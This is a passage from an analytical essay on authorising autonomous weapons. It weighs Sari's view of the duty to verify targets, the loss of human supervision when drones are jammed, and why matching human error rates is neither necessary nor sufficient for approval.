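An urgent need can justify acting on weaker evidence, which gives commanders a reason to exaggerate the need. They can also inflate it by describing the mission broadly. "Stop all rocket fire from the province" calls for a much larger search than "destroy the battery that fired last night". Deveraux's idea of matching the level of authority to the weapon could help if it also took account of the size of the mission. A brigade might approve a search of 100 km² but need its division's approval for one of 2,500 km². Deveraux reasonably warns against keeping the authority too high, since a weapon that only the defence secretary can release is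 of little use to a battalion. But someone other than the officer who wants the strike should check her description of the need.

### Sari's argument about verification

Sari's main argument challenges the idea that a commander can finish her legal work before launch. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges people planning an attack to check, by every feasible means, that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four parts, which for the launcher mission would be:

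1. Someone or something gathers information about an object in the farmland.
2. It assesses how reliable that information is.
3. Someone settles the legal question, which is easy here because a rocket launcher is a military objective by nature.
4. Someone or something confirms that this particular object is one of those launchers.

The commander can do the third part before launch but not the fourth, because there is no particular object to confirm yet. Sari points out that the duty concerns the actual object the weapon will hit, not its type. Knowing that launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the shape under a tree is a launcher and not a lorry. If the drones choose the target, the commander can't have completed the duty when she activates them.

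The same problem affects other duties, such as weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, which nobody can do without knowing where the launcher is and what is next to it. Sari therefore rejects the ICRC's view that users must complete these assessments at activation for every strike the weapon might make. The ICRC also holds that only people may make legal determinations. In Sari's view, the two claims together would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, because users can't verify a target that doesn't yet exist and the machine may not verify it for them later. Neither the ICRC nor most governments accept that conclusion. Sari would avoid it by letting machines carry out parts of the duty if they do so well enough.

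The ICRC can reasonably reply that a commander who has made sure an area contains only enemy launchers has in a sense verified everything the drones could hit, even though she can't point to a particular launcher in advance. This is convincing in a closed military zone, where the two positions would lead her to do much the same things. It is much weaker for farmland with 20 lorries in it, where her assurance depends on the drones telling the objects apart. Sari's description is more accurate here, because the drones complete the verification whether or not the law treats them as doing so.

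Sari's argument leaves the threshold in place but makes the question about performance stricter. If the drones carry out part of a legal duty, testers must show that they can do so. The amount of evidence needed depends on the weapon. The Harpy recognises a radar by the signal that makes it a target and strikes at once. Its manufacturer says it aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting. Sari contrasts it with a hypothetical weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets from images. An operator normally assigns each SPICE-250 a target, but Sari's version searches an area for several types of target and ranks what it finds. It relies on learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, and must track the chosen object until impact. The launcher-hunting drones are closer to this weapon than to the Harpy, so testers need much more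 evidence for them.

Sari describes three options for meeting the duties that remain after launch. The drones could send their pictures to a person who makes the judgment, which is slow and requires a link. They could weigh civilian harm themselves, but Sari says current AI is not sophisticated enough. Or they could break off the attack whenever they detect something civilian nearby, as the 200-metre rule in the example requires.

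The third option suits the threshold best because testers can check it. It also has a military disadvantage, which Sari acknowledges. An enemy who worked out the rule could park every launcher beside a barn. The law forbids using civilians as a shield, but the drones would still return without attacking. The brigade would then have to send a piloted aircraft or soldiers, or leave the launcher alone. The rule also protects only what the drones can detect. They might not detect a family asleep in a tent under the trees, so the brigade would still need to know who was in the area.

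### When nobody can call the drones back

Cook gives three reasons why armed forces want fully autonomous weapons. An attack may come too fast for people to respond, there may be too many targets at once, or the weapon may have to operate without communications. In the first two cases, someone nearby can often switch the weapon off after it makes a mistake, as a ship's crew can with Phalanx. Armed forces have the strongest reason to want autonomy in the third case, where people can't correct the weapon because no one is nearby and it has no communications.

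The most serious objection to a threshold based on need is that the same jamming that makes autonomy necessary also makes it more dangerous. Boulanin and colleagues describe three kinds of control: limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings, and human supervision. Losing the communications link removes most of the supervision, so the other two have to make up for it.

The US directive requires autonomous weapons that can't finish within their limits to get new instructions or stop. Deveraux observes that this rule puts an extra burden on units that rely on these weapons where communications are poor. The burden seems justified, because the alternative is to let a drone widen its own search when nobody can see what it is doing.

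A weapon should therefore be allowed to do less when it loses its link. While the link works, the brigade might let its drones search 2,500 km², with an operator approving each strike. When it fails, the drones could search only the 100 km² that the staff have studied and attack only launchers with raised tubes, until the hour runs out. A design that gave the drones more freedom when jammed would let the enemy decide when they could strike without approval, for example by jamming them near a convoy of refugees in order to film an atrocity.

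Planned contacts can also replace some of the supervision. Cook's suggestion that the submarine hunter check in regularly would work for drones that can fly back into radio range every 20 minutes. Work likewise supports having a person review an attack partway through, where feasible and useful. Each check gives the target time to escape, so a commander may want fewer checks against launchers that move every ten minutes than against a bunker.

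A working link doesn't guarantee that a supervisor will step in when needed, either. People supervise machines poorly when they seldom have to intervene. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula under which a team needs one person for each vehicle, one for each payload (such as a camera or a weapon), and one safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke developed the formula from work on robots, and more capable software may reduce the number. But if a brigade assigned two tired soldiers to watch ten drones, an approver should probably rely on their veto only a little more than if the link were down.

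Some missions will fail to meet the threshold on these grounds. If the drones need a person to tell launchers from lorries and jamming prevents anyone from doing so, the brigade has shown that it needs autonomy but not that its drones can operate safely without that person, and it may have to attack the jammer first.

### Whether matching human error rates is enough

The Afghan casualty figures that Work cites lend some support to the seemingly natural idea of approving a weapon once it makes no more mistakes than people do, but they show only what share of the casualties came from mistaken identity. They don't give the rate that the drones would have to match, which is how often soldiers wrongly decide to attack when they look at a civilian.

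Testers could measure that rate by giving crews and software the same images under the same time pressure. If people wrongly attacked 0.2% of non-targets and the drones 0.1%, testers would need about 23,500 encounters for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. They would also have to decide which people to test, because the crew that attacked the hospital in Kunduz would set a very low standard, while rested experts with clear video might set one that no drone could meet.

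Equal error rates can lead to very unequal harm. Suppose a pilot and the drones both wrongly attack 0.1% of the non-targets they examine, but a pilot has time to examine only 20 vehicles on a mission while the drones examine 500. The pilot has a 2% chance of at least one wrongful attack and the drones have a 39% chance. If pilots' mistakes are also less alike than the drones' mistakes, an army that relies on pilots is less likely to carry out 50 wrongful attacks in one night.

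The average soldier may be the wrong comparison, because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets. Sari therefore argues that if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine can, the duty requires their involvement, other things being equal. A person and a machine together may do better than either alone. If the brigade can have an operator check each launcher over a working video link, it is not enough for the drones to match an unaided soldier.

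Where people can't check targets, the alternatives to drones may be much worse than a careful soldier. Work recalls that half of the US bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets. If the brigade would otherwise fire unguided rockets into the farmland, drones that make more mistakes than a good pilot might still kill fewer farmers. But the brigade could also do nothing, and even if drones are better than a barrage, they may be worse than waiting for a clear night.

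Matching human performance is therefore useful evidence, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for approval. An approver should compare the drones with the best option the brigade has, count the expected number of wrongful attacks over all the missions it plans, and refuse approval if that number is too high even for the best option. Boulanin and colleagues add that the user must be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects and able to limit them as the law requires, regardless of how well anyone else performs. A commander who has no idea what her drones will do in snow doesn't meet this requirement, even if her pilots would do worse.
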